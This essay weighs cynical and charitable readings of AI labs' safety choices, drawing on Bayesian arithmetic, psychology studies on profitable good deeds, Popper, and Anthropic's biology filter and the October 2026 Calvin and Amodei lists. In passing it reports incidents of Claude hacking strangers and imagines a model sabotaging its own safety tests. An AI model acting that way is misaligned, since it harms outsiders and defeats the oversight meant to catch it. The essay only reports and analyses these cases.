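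A lab's search for profitable measures also weakens the argument from patterns. A concerned lab that has found a profitable way to reduce a danger has less reason to pay for a costly one. If such labs accept only a fifth of costly measures for this reason, each refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 0.84, and four refusals lower the chance that the lab is concerned from 40% to 25% instead of 5%. Tarn can use this excuse only if its profitable measures dealt with the same dangers as the costly ones it refused. Popular parental controls, for example, are not a cheaper substitute for securing a model against hackers.

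The other assumption behind the 5% is that the four refusals are independent, meaning that, for a given kind of lab, one refusal makes the next no more likely. But they could easily share a cause. Tarn may have nearly run out of cash that year, or its managers may have wrongly believed that measures of this type don't work. In the extreme case, the first refusal guaranteed the other three, so the four count as one and the chance is 26%.

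In a less extreme and more realistic case, concerned labs have lean years, when they take 10% of costly measures, and equally many rich years, when they take 90%. They still take half overall. Four refusals in one year now lower the chance that a lab is concerned only to about 21%, since the year was probably a lean one. Four refusals spread over a mix of rich and lean years would bring it much closer to the original 5%. So a critic should consider when the refusals happened and what reasons the lab gave at the time, as well as how many there were.

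### How people judge good deeds that pay

People do not usually judge motives this way. Psychologists have studied how people respond when charity or environmentalism turns out to be profitable, though not in experiments about AI labs.

*No Good Deed Goes Unquestioned* (Critcher and Dunning, 2011) is the research closest to the argument above. Across four studies, it found that people who think about selfless behaviour tend to reinterpret it as self-interested, but do not search selfish behaviour for selfless motives. When participants in the first study learned that selfless behaviour was common, they saw more self-interest in it. That response may be partly reasonable, because if nearly everyone does something, there may well be an ordinary incentive to do it. Two further studies, which used a Bayesian analysis to compare people's judgements with their own prior beliefs, found a bias that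 is harder to justify. People saw more self-interest in apparently selfless acts than those beliefs warranted, but about the right amount in apparently selfish acts.

Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, ran four experiments on how people judge good deeds that also benefit the doer. In the first, 162 adults read about a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Those who read that she worked at a homeless shelter rated his morality at 4.75 out of 9, while those who read that she worked at a coffee shop rated it at 5.62, even though his motive was equally selfish in both stories and he did more good at the shelter. When a third group read both stories, the difference disappeared.

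Another experiment suggested that people would give up money because of this reaction, though the choice was hypothetical. Ninety-three participants chose between two fundraisers, one of whom took a percentage and often raised far more. Those who imagined running a charity gave up about $173,000 on average to avoid hiring him, compared with about $59,000 for those who imagined running a corporation.

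Newman and Cain think that people compare a self-interested good deed with a purer version of it and judge it worse, but don't compare plain selfishness with anything. To test this, they told 145 people about a shop owner who tried to attract customers by spending millions on either charity or advertising. Charity scored 5.70 and advertising 6.34, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But when the story added that he could have chosen the other option, charity scored 6.53 and advertising 5.49, apparently because readers hadn't otherwise considered that he might have done no good at all.

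In these stories, however, readers already knew that the man was selfish. Their low ratings show how people judge a selfish motive they know about, but not whether people wrongly infer one from a profit. The fourth experiment is closer to the situation of someone judging a lab. It described a real campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits from certain products to fight disease, but it didn't state Gap's motives. Among 206 participants, those who read only about the donation rated Gap's morality at 7.12. Those who also read that Gap kept the other half rated it at 5.93, almost the same as the 5.86 from people who had read nothing about the campaign. Learning about the profit removed nearly all the credit Gap got for donating, which is roughly what Bayes' rule recommends, although ratings are not probabilities. Those who learned about the profit did like Gap less, rating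 it at 5.16 for liking, compared with 5.74 among those who had not read about the campaign.

The effect has held up well. In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) registered their methods and predictions, then repeated the shop owner and fundraiser experiments with 501 Americans. The shop owner scored 5.28 when he gave to charity and 6.76 when he advertised, a much bigger difference than in the original, and the reminder again reversed the difference. The researchers also asked how deceptive he was, and people rated him higher when he gave to charity (5.06) than when he advertised (3.36).

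### Profit or pretence?

That extra question mattered, because later experiments suggest that people mind the pretence more than the profit. *Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) reports six experiments with 4,732 participants in total. One repeated the volunteer story with 798 people and found a similar result, with scores of 4.63 for the homeless shelter and 5.33 for the coffee shop. In a new version, the man tells the woman beforehand that he is only there because he wants to date her. The scores were then 5.07 and 5.09, so he was no longer penalised for doing good.

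In another of Hafenbrädl's stories, the owner of a drug company seeks loans for a medicine that she will give away in poor countries but that will also earn her $7 million. When she told lenders about the free medicine and left out the profit, she scored 6.32, below the 7.45 for an owner who planned no charity. When she mentioned both, she scored 7.99, although the profit was the same in all three cases.

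Research on companies points the same way, although an early study seemed to show the opposite. Tamar Makov and George Newman published four experiments on profitable environmentalism in 2016. In the first, as Collins reported in *Environmentally Conscious Advertising Can Backfire*, 463 people saw one of two real advertisements for the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, along with an invented news article about how the company had benefited. Those who saw the advertisement urging people not to buy a jacket, and read about the resulting profits, rated Patagonia 5.4 out of 9 on average, compared with 6 to 6.3 in the other conditions. In the second, 123 people read about both Patagonia's profits and its environmental work, and they rated it worse if they read about the profits first. Makov and Newman concluded that even a company that truly cares about the environment could suffer for profiting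 from its efforts.

One of their other experiments described a phone company that collected old handsets and resold them. People rated the company lower when this was presented as a recycling programme than when it was presented as a business opportunity. Alempaki, Isoni and Read (2023), in *Deception aversion, communal norm violation and consumer responses to prosocial initiatives*, noticed that the company in the recycling version had also misled its customers, who handed over their phones for recycling. They repeated the experiment with 285 people and added a version that kept the environmental purpose and the profit but removed the deception. The misleading programme scored 5.33, the business version 6.43 and the honest environmental version 6.64.

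In a larger study of 1,007 people, they varied deception and profit separately. Deception lowered the company's rating by almost two points whether or not the company made money, and profit had no detectable effect. They also twice repeated another experiment by Makov and Newman, in which the company deceived nobody, and found no effect of profit the first time and a small one the second. Profit alone may therefore lower a company's rating a little, but much less than deception does.

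Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier had reached a similar view in a 2003 study, described in *Coming Clean* (Coppock, 2003). They asked 160 students to judge unnamed companies with charitable programmes, such as a software firm that paid its employees to teach computer skills. In some versions, the firm said only that it hoped to relieve a social problem. In others, it admitted that it also hoped to sell more software. When the firm's interest was obvious, leaving it out lowered the firm's ratings and admitting it did not. But students who had not noticed that interest thought less of the firm when it admitted it.

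If the public judges labs in the same way, a lab that saves money by delaying a model should say so, at least when critics will notice anyway. A lab that presents a profitable measure as a sacrifice invites the harsher judgement and may deserve it. But we can't infer the lab's motive from the omission. Tarn might delay its model entirely because of the hospitals and not mention the chips because its press office thinks they would weaken the story.

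### Can the suspicious be right?

If Critcher and Dunning are right that people over-detect self-interest, a person's feeling that a lab is selfish is weaker evidence than it seems to that person. But defenders of the labs can't use these experiments to dismiss the cynical reading, because people who see self-interest too often can still be right about a particular lab. The way to find out is to look at what the lab has turned down.

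Hafenbrädl doubts that the reaction is a bias. On this view, people give praise, trust and status for good deeds that require sacrifice because the person who does them is likely to do good again when it is inconvenient. If profitable deeds earned the same praise, praise would no longer encourage sacrifice. The arithmetic also supports withholding credit for a profitable measure, since a costly measure raised Tarn to 87% and a profitable one left it at 40%. Hafenbrädl's argument does not justify rating Tarn below a lab that did nothing, unless Tarn also pretended to have made a sacrifice.

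In the last of Hafenbrädl's experiments, which used real money, admitting a financial motive for a donation reduced the loss of trust but did not prevent it. Some players gave to charity only after the experimenter offered them a bonus for it. Other players then decided how much of 30 cents to entrust to them. They sent 5.6 cents less than they had planned to send a stranger when the donor announced the donation but hid the bonus, and 2.6 cents less when the donor admitted the bonus. They sent 4.6 cents less to people who had refused to donate.

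Once a lab learns from these studies that admitting a private benefit protects its reputation, it has a selfish reason to be frank, and a lab unconcerned about safety will admit the benefit about as readily as a concerned one. The public may still benefit from learning something true about the measure, but as evidence of motive the admission has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

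## When does the cynical reading become impossible to test?

The philosopher Karl Popper criticised Alfred Adler's theory that feelings of inferiority drive human behaviour because it explained opposite acts equally well. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, the first man needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper recalled telling Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory. Adler explained it easily, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that he supposed Adler would now add this case to the count.

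Adler's followers were impressed that his theory fitted every case. Popper thought this was its weakness, because a theory that fits everything people could do is unfalsifiable, meaning no evidence could count against it.

The cynical reading of AI labs can become untestable in the same way. A critic could say that Anthropic withheld Mythos for marketing and began selling Fable two months later out of greed. If a critic treats both withholding and releasing a model as evidence of self-interest, no release decision can count in a lab's favour.

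Explaining opposite actions by one motive can be reasonable, though. A greengrocer who raises the price of strawberries in a heatwave and halves it just before closing time wants money both times. We can test this explanation because it predicts when to expect each price, and anyone can check the weather and the time. Adler's theory would have been testable too if it had predicted which men who feel inferior would drown a child and which would rescue one. Likewise, proponents of the cynical reading have to specify, before the lab decides, when a selfish lab would hold a model back and when it would sell it.

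The "marketing" and "greed" explanations often come from different critics, and each critic's view may be testable. Only someone who accepts both explanations and picks whichever fits the latest news has Adler's problem.

### Lincoln and the piglets

Psychological egoism, the view that people only ever act for their own benefit, however generous they seem, is a much older theory of this kind. Joel Feinberg's essay *Psychological Egoism* (1958) retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln defends this view to a fellow passenger on a coach, then stops the coach to pull some piglets out of a swamp. When the passenger asks where the selfishness was in that, Lincoln replies that it was the very essence of selfishness, since he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there.

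Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, had answered this argument in his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726. Getting something pleases us only if we already wanted it, so the pleasure can't be what we wanted in the first place. Egoists confuse having a desire with desiring one's own benefit. Lincoln would have lost his peace of mind only because he cared what happened to the pigs. His desire was his own, as everyone's is, but it was for the pigs to live.

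Feinberg added that egoism can become true by definition. If an act counts as selfish merely because the person wanted to do it, then "selfish" just means "voluntary", and we learn nothing about people from the claim that all voluntary acts are selfish. We would still need a word to distinguish Lincoln from a man who stops the coach to steal the pigs.

Egoists can reply that a generous person must be after some less obvious reward. The ninth-century writer Muhammad ibn al-Jahm al-Barmaki is said to have argued that nobody deserves thanks for a good deed, because the person who did it wanted a reward from God, a reward or praise from other people, or to soothe his own pity. This list covers every possible good deed, but counting the last motive as selfish is the mistake that Butler pointed out.

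A founder who believes AI could kill everyone presumably believes it could kill him too, so he has a selfish reason to prevent it. If that counts as self-interest, the cynical reading is compatible with everything even the most frightened founder says, and the dispute is only over words. To disagree with the sincere account, a critic has to use "self-interest" to mean private benefit, which the lab gains and the rest of the world does not.

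### How the estimate moves

Even a critic who sticks to private benefit can end up with an untestable claim. To predict what a selfish lab will do, the critic has to estimate what the lab would gain from each option and expect it to choose the most profitable one. If the lab does something else, either it isn't purely selfish or the estimate was wrong, and the critic can always keep the claim by blaming the estimate.

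Suppose Tarn withholds a model that would have earned it $200 million. A critic who thinks Tarn acts only for private benefit should have expected a release. But the critic can now argue that the delay made Tarn look careful, which is worth $80 million, and that it attracted researchers and will soften future regulation, which together are worth another $130 million. By this accounting, the delay was selfish because it left Tarn $10 million better off than a release would have.

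This could be correct. Reputation, recruits and favourable rules are real benefits, and Tarn's managers may have made the same calculation. But none of these benefits has a market price, and the critic arrived at the figures by assuming that Tarn must have profited, so the figures can't be evidence that it did.

One way to make the cynical reading testable is to apply the critic's own figures to other decisions. If looking careful is worth $80 million to Tarn, Tarn should have accepted a $5 million outside audit that would have won it similar headlines. If Tarn turned the audit down, either the $80 million figure is wrong or Tarn doesn't simply follow its interests. The critic may have a good reason to think the audit would have impressed nobody, but each such reason makes the theory more specific and easier to check against the next case.

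When a critic keeps the estimate loose, the resulting theory becomes less probable each time a more specific rival predicts correctly. The probabilities of restraint and release must add up to 100%, so a theory that fits both equally well can give each only 50%. Suppose that under a rival theory Tarn has a 90% chance of showing restraint in each of its next five decisions, and it shows restraint in all five. Each outcome was 1.8 times as likely under the rival theory. By Bayes' rule these ratios multiply, and 1.8 to the fifth power is about 19. Someone who started out 90% sure of the loose theory and 10% sure of the rival should now be only about 32% sure of the loose theory, although none of the decisions contradicted it.

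The rival gained its lead by making forecasts that could have failed. One wrong forecast out of five would have cut that lead to about 2 to 1, and two would have put the rival behind by about 4 to 1. The loose theory can never lose ground this way, so people who hold it can feel that events keep proving them right while better forecasters overtake them.

A cynic can avoid the penalty for vagueness by making a specific forecast. "Tarn will hold models back while it is short of chips and release them within a month of new chips arriving" is cynical, and it could have been the winning rival. Thompson's forecasts about Anthropic were also both cynical and specific.

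### Three versions of the cynical reading

People use "the cynical reading" to mean three different claims. The first is that whatever a company does must be in its interest, or the company wouldn't have done it. This is true by definition, even of a lab that gave away all its money and closed, so nobody can refute it. But it doesn't help anyone predict whether a lab will delay its next model.

The adjustable version makes a real claim, that labs take safety measures for private benefit, but it leaves the critic free to decide after each measure what the benefit was. Most casual cynicism about AI labs seems to be of this kind. It has some use because it helps people decide where to look, and sometimes they will find evidence such as a memo about the marketing value of a delay. Until they do, a run of safety measures that fit the theory gives it no additional support.

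In the version fixed in advance, the critic specifies which benefit the lab is after, roughly how much it is worth, and what the lab will do if the benefit disappears. This is the only one of the three versions that a lab's conduct could refute, so it is the only one that conduct can support.

Asking someone what a lab could do in the coming year to change their mind shows which version of the cynical reading they hold. Someone who answers "nothing" is treating the reading as true by definition. Someone who says the lab would have to do something that really hurt it, but won't say how we would recognise the harm, holds the adjustable version. The claim can also change during an argument. A critic may say that safety is a sales pitch and then, when shown a safety measure that didn't help sales, say instead that companies do what suits them. The new claim is harder to refute, but the critic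 should then withdraw the one about sales.

### Do only profit-maximisers survive?

The best fixed version of the cynical reading is that training frontier models costs so much that a lab has to keep attracting customers and investors. Labs that give up profit for safety will fall behind those that don't, until only profit-maximisers are left at the frontier. On this account, nobody has to lie. The founders may be terrified of what they are building, but if they act on that fear when it is expensive, they will lose their place to somebody who doesn't.

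In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that economists can predict much about an industry without knowing what its managers think, because firms that lose money disappear whatever their managers intend. Anthropic now faces some of this pressure. According to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*, the company must show its new shareholders that it can keep growing and make a profit.

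This argument rules out a good deal. If it is right, no lab could give up large profits year after year, get nothing in return and stay at the frontier. Two labs in the same commercial position couldn't behave differently for long just because their founders had different beliefs. A safety measure would soon disappear once it stopped helping the business, and a new chief executive who cared less about safety would change little, because the old one's concern had little effect.

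The argument that labs lose ground to competitors when they make sacrifices still allows for a single expensive mistake, or for a lab that sacrifices itself for its principles and stops competing. So its defenders have to say how soon a sacrifice should set a lab back. If they say two years, we can check in two years. If they say "eventually", they can claim that even a lab that has made sacrifices for a decade will lose ground later, and the argument can again be adjusted to fit any evidence.

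The argument may prove less than cynics want, for two reasons. First, Alchian himself said that firms survive by making positive profits, which needn't be the largest possible. A lab with a popular product may be able to afford many precautions before its survival is at risk. Second, Anthropic's investors can't outvote its founders if the founders stay united. They can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, but that matters much less to a lab that doesn't need to raise money than to one that does.

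The other doubt is about motive. Suppose two committed vegetarians open vegetarian restaurants, one near a university and one in a town full of cattle ranchers. The one in the ranching town soon closes. The one near the university makes good money, but its owner would refuse to serve steak even if steak were more profitable. Similarly, competition could remove every lab whose precautions lose money and leave labs whose precautions are profitable, including some run by people who would have taken those precautions anyway. So even if the argument shows that lasting safety measures are profitable, it doesn't show that labs took them for the profit.

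### Testing the biology safeguards

In October 2026, Dario Amodei complained in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI that any decision "can always be portrayed as a nefarious scheme". Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer.

Amodei is right that a determined critic can always think of a scheme, but a crooked company could truthfully say the same, so his remark isn't evidence that Anthropic's decisions were innocent. It is more useful to describe the alleged scheme in specific terms and work out what we would expect to see if it were real.

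One of the nine decisions was to put unusually strict biology safeguards on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's reason was that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

The most obvious motive a cynic could allege is that Anthropic wants drug discovery for itself and is keeping its best model from others who might find the drugs first. This is not far-fetched. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that the company had built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Six days after Amodei's reply to Calvin, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude*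 (2026) announced that the company had started discovering its own drugs, including for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. By then, outside professionals had been unable to use Fable for drug development for more than four months.

The allegation explains that last fact, but it doesn't explain well why the original block was so broad. A company that wanted to keep drug discovery for itself would have no reason to turn away patients asking about their lab results or students asking about their coursework, and every such refusal annoyed a customer. Fear of weapons explains the breadth better, provided that Anthropic couldn't yet build a more precise filter.

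In August, Anthropic loosened the filter, and in its own tests the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. A company that wanted to keep drug research for itself would have unblocked homework questions and left these fields blocked, but so would a company afraid of weapons, because the same knowledge can be used to make drugs and weapons. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure medicine that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The August change is therefore almost no help in deciding between the two explanations.

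The allegation also implies that Anthropic would keep potential competitors away from its best biology tools, but its partnerships and access programme count against simple hoarding. Its drug-development partners include the pharmaceutical company Bristol Myers Squibb and several biotechnology firms. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that it is working with the US government on a programme to give life-science professionals access to its Mythos-class models and has enrolled the first participants.

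A critic can reply that Anthropic doesn't want to keep everyone out, only to choose who gets in and profit from the choice. This may well be true, but it is a new allegation and needs its own prediction. If it is right, Anthropic should admit firms that offer it good commercial terms before equally trustworthy firms that compete with its own drug programmes. If Anthropic is instead worried about weapons, admission should depend on security checks, and a competitor that passes them should get in as fast as a partner. A long queue wouldn't be strong evidence for either reading, because the government is involved and may be causing the delay.

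Anthropic itself described a better-supported private benefit that has nothing to do with drugs. The broad filter let the company release Fable to everyone else while it worked on a more precise one. Holding the model back until the safeguards improved would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". So whether the block cost Anthropic money depends on the alternative. Anthropic lost biologists as customers compared with launching in June with a light filter, and Amodei says that rivals sometimes use the restrictions in their sales pitches. But it gained weeks or months of extra revenue compared with waiting for a better filter.

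That suggests a mixed account in which the lab feared weapons too much to launch with light filtering but didn't delay for long because it wanted revenue. This account fits more of the facts than a plot to corner the market in medicines does.

Refuting one selfish motive doesn't establish concern about harm, because two other explanations involve neither greed nor a well-founded fear. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post from June 2026, an anonymous biologist blames poor execution and fear-mongering. Among other errors in a public biology test that Anthropic had released, the biologist found a question about a "human organ" whose data came from mice. A company that makes such mistakes might also misjudge how dangerous its model is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the nine measures were costly and doubts that any was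 a nefarious scheme, but believes that legitimate outside considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

### What the critics can say in reply

An untestable claim may still be true, as Popper acknowledged. He thought that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, and that untestable ideas sometimes develop into good science, as the ancient Greek Empedocles' speculations about the origin of species anticipated evolution. A person may therefore still believe that labs care only about private benefit, even in a form that no event could contradict, but they can't cite events in support of it. Their confidence has to come from something else, such as what they know of companies in general.

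Critics may add that it is sensible to start out suspicious of a powerful company with a lot to gain. Amodei more or less concedes this in his reply to Calvin, where he wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't get harshly criticised basically every day. The public can demand proof from every lab without assuming bad faith, just as an auditor counts the cash in every till without believing that every cashier steals. But if the tills are correct for ten years, the auditor should think better of the cashiers, even while continuing to count.

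The critics' most convincing reply is that the labs hold the evidence, so it seems unfair to tell outsiders that their suspicions are untestable when the company they suspect is withholding what they need to test them. The anonymous biologist couldn't inspect the biosecurity evaluations that Anthropic used to justify its safeguards. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of how Anthropic judged one model's chemical and biological risks, criticizes the company for disclosing no independent evaluation of its findings on those risks, though it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to review for other dangers. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible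 biological weapons*. If this is true, the danger is real, but the public has to rely on the company's account.

Anthropic has a good reason not to publish such material, since a detailed account of how a model helps with weapons could help someone make them. That reason doesn't justify withholding it from vetted reviewers who agree to secrecy. But the material would mostly show how dangerous the model was. To learn why Anthropic blocked drug research, an investigator would also need its pre-launch sales forecasts and the messages between its drug-discovery team and the people who designed the filter.

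A claim that outsiders can't check because they lack documents is different from one that no document could ever refute. Suppose a critic says that the drug-discovery team asked for the block to keep competitors out. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm or refute that today, but the accusation is testable because a leak, a lawsuit or an inspector with access to the company's email could later provide the evidence.

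## Is the charitable reading any easier to test?

The charitable reading can be as hard to test as the cynical one. On this reading, concern about AI's dangers explains a lab's conduct, including its commercial conduct. Its best-known form is Anthropic's "race to the top" argument, which gives the company a safety reason to compete hard. A defender who uses that argument to explain everything Anthropic does has the same problem as Adler, whose theory could explain any patient.

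### How the race to the top works

The strategy depends on other companies imitating Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects them to adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes and to match the practices that help it hire good people. He also expects its published risk analyses to help society oversee the industry. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

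Rivals would have little commercial reason to copy a practice that brought Anthropic no recruits, customers or good coverage. So on Amodei's own account, Anthropic's safety measures should bring it private benefits, and a critic who finds such a benefit has found something we would expect on either reading. His request to recruits is a little harder for a cynic to explain, because a company that cared only about winning recruits would rather its rivals didn't learn why they were losing them. But the message also flatters Anthropic, and sending it requires no sacrifice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to look like a good fit, and so mislead the other company about what attracts people.

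Amodei says the strategy works better for the leading company, because it can pull the others up more strongly. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He calls this a real tension that Anthropic has handled imperfectly, and adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

### What would the strategy forbid?

If safety requires being at the frontier, raising money, buying chips and speeding up research all count as safety work. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". A defender of the charitable reading can answer that selling shares pays for the computers that keep Anthropic at the frontier.

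Restraint fits the charitable reading just as well. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. According to Constantin, Amodei said the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. Defenders count the wait as a safety measure, but if Anthropic had rushed Mythos out in February, they could have said it needed the lead.

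A real trade-off can explain opposite acts, as it did for the greengrocer, if someone states its terms. Suppose Tarn could double its chips, which would put it three months further ahead but bring dangerous models one month closer for everyone. Amodei's essay names both effects but doesn't say how to weigh them, so a defender could argue either that a lab racing to the top should buy the chips or that it shouldn't.

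Anthropic's strategy once ruled out more than it does now. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and quit in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) recalls that the company was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Outsiders could have tested the second position, because a model well ahead of everyone else's would have violated it. Each change may have been wise, but a defender who treats all three positions as equally good evidence of concern makes the charitable reading untestable, just as a critic makes the cynical reading untestable by retreating from "it's advertising" to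 "companies do what suits them".

The charitable reading still rules out Anthropic continuing to build AI once it believes it can't do so safely. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This may be a serious commitment, but it depends on a belief inside Anthropic, and he doesn't say what evidence would change it. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei "has to take this position", that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify the strategy. If so, Anthropic will stop only if it loses the belief it most needs to justify its strategy. The promise would be easier to test if Amodei named a result that would make Anthropic stop, such as a model that sabotages its own safety tests and that Anthropic can't fix within six months, and let outsiders judge whether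 that had happened.

The strategy also implies some prohibitions that Amodei doesn't state. A lab that wants others to copy its safety techniques can't keep them as trade secrets, and it can't use its influence to weaken the law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that Anthropic had long defended its pursuit of the lead partly by saying it would gain influence over policy in Washington.

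CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers a more specific plan from the company's behaviour and thinks it deeply flawed. On this account, Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research before going further. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. A defender who adopted this version would be predicting that Anthropic will pause when it reaches that limit and let its rivals catch up, and this prediction could prove wrong.

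### Calvin's nine acts and Amodei's nine

Anthropic's critics and defenders argued over the two readings in public in October 2026, after a draft federal AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress leaked. Safety advocates objected that the bill was weak, and Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended it. On 19 October Calvin, Encode AI's chief strategy officer, wrote that Cimino's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that he thought fit poorly with its mission. Amodei replied two days later with his list of nine costly decisions.

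Mowshowitz reproduced both lists. Calvin's first four items were about speed: an in-house team designing chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Anthropic's statement that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks, and heavy internal spending on accelerating research. The next two were about Anthropic's own rules. It had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control, and its weaker second framework placed no binding limits on how it uses models internally. The last three were about what it had said to or about governments. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back. It also commented after a White House accord on superintelligence that "you can't do safety from second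 place", and it had shared the draft bill.

Amodei called the first four ordinary business that had begun before his September essay on slowing down. He defended the two changes to the rules as necessary for flexibility. He agreed Anthropic could have handled the last three better and took responsibility for them. He said much of what Calvin criticised followed from the race to the top, which he thought was far more effective for a company at the frontier. He also said his own list far outweighed Calvin's.

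For each reading, the table sorts all eighteen acts by whether someone who held that reading, and knew nothing else about the past year, would have expected them. "Some versions" means the answer depends on which private benefit the cynic thinks Anthropic wants.

| Act | Listed by | Charitable reading expects it? | Cynical reading expects it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house chip team | Calvin | Yes | Yes |
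| $500 billion of computing deals | Calvin | Yes | Yes |
| Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks | Calvin | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy spending to speed up research | Calvin | Yes | Yes |
| "Second place" comment | Calvin | Yes | Yes |
| Dropping the promise to stop alone | Calvin | No | Yes |
| Weaker second framework | Calvin | No | Yes |
| Letter to Congress about the hacking | Calvin | No | Yes |
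| Draft federal bill | Calvin | No | Yes |
| Essay on AI policy | Amodei | Yes | Yes |
| Support for export controls on chips | Amodei | Yes | Yes |
| Long safety reports on its models | Amodei | Yes | Yes |
| Support for California's SB 53 | Amodei | Yes | Some versions |
| Holding Mythos back | Amodei | Yes | Some versions |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled firms | Amodei | Yes | Some versions |
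| Strict biology safeguards | Amodei | Yes | No |
| Dispute with the Pentagon | Amodei | Yes | No |
| 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | Amodei | No | No |

These verdicts rely on hindsight, and a reader could fairly change several of them. Support for SB 53 fits the theory that Anthropic wants rules its rivals can't meet, but not the theory that safety talk is only advertising, since Amodei says the company backed the bill when regulation was very unpopular and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Export controls get a plain "yes" from the cynic because they deprive Chinese rivals of chips. The stock contribution is generous, but that doesn't show fear of AI. A cynic might have expected a gift shortly before a company sold shares to the public, though probably a smaller one.

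Eight of the eighteen acts fit both readings equally well, so they don't favour either. They include all four items that Amodei called ordinary business. If any company in Anthropic's position would have made those deals, they aren't a sign of bad faith, but they can't be evidence of the mission either.

Of the rest, four favour the cynical reading and five favour the charitable one to some degree. That difference shouldn't be counted as a narrow win for Amodei, because each man chose his examples to make a case and neither list is a full record. The two men were also addressing different questions. Calvin wanted to know whether Anthropic had acted against its mission, while Amodei showed that it had sometimes made sacrifices for that mission, and one company can do both.

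Amodei's concession could make the charitable reading untestable too. In Mowshowitz's summary, he seems to think the right number of mistakes isn't zero. That is sensible, but if a defender can label any awkward act a mistake, no new evidence can count against the charitable reading. Honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the company and sometimes help it. The letter, the comment and the bill all favoured Anthropic. If each had been equally likely to go either way, that would happen one time in eight. But Calvin picked them because they favoured Anthropic, and the overbroad biology filter went against it, so a fair test would need a full list of Anthropic's errors.

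A mixed account fits both lists better than either pure reading does. Anthropic may give up money more readily than freedom of action. Most of Amodei's examples involve lost sales, time or goodwill. The four examples that best support Calvin are a dropped promise, a framework with little binding force, a letter that made an incident look less alarming to legislators, and a bill that critics said would make it hard for the government to block a model. Anthropic's support for SB 53 counts against this account, though that law mainly requires companies to disclose information. The two lists can't confirm the account, because it is based on them. If it is right, Anthropic will accept further losses that it can reverse later and resist rules that somebody else enforces.

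Mowshowitz's verdict is also mixed. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it significantly, and sometimes doesn't, and that the best available company can still fall short of what is needed. His larger complaint is that by racing towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, Anthropic induces its rivals to join both races. He considers its idea of "the top" badly inadequate, and he notes Amodei's admission that a company can pursue it from second place. None of these criticisms requires bad faith on Anthropic's part. He comes closer to alleging it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where he says the bill's high bar for blocking models "looks like choosing to prioritize their business interests".

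### Believing what suits you

A lab's interests can change what people believe, but both readings so far have assumed that its beliefs and interests are separate.

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein described a series of experiments on this in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Pairs of students read the file on a real Texas lawsuit in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000 after a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before bargaining over a settlement, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs still guessed considerably higher than the defendants. When students learned their side only after reading the file, the gap shrank by more than half, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%.

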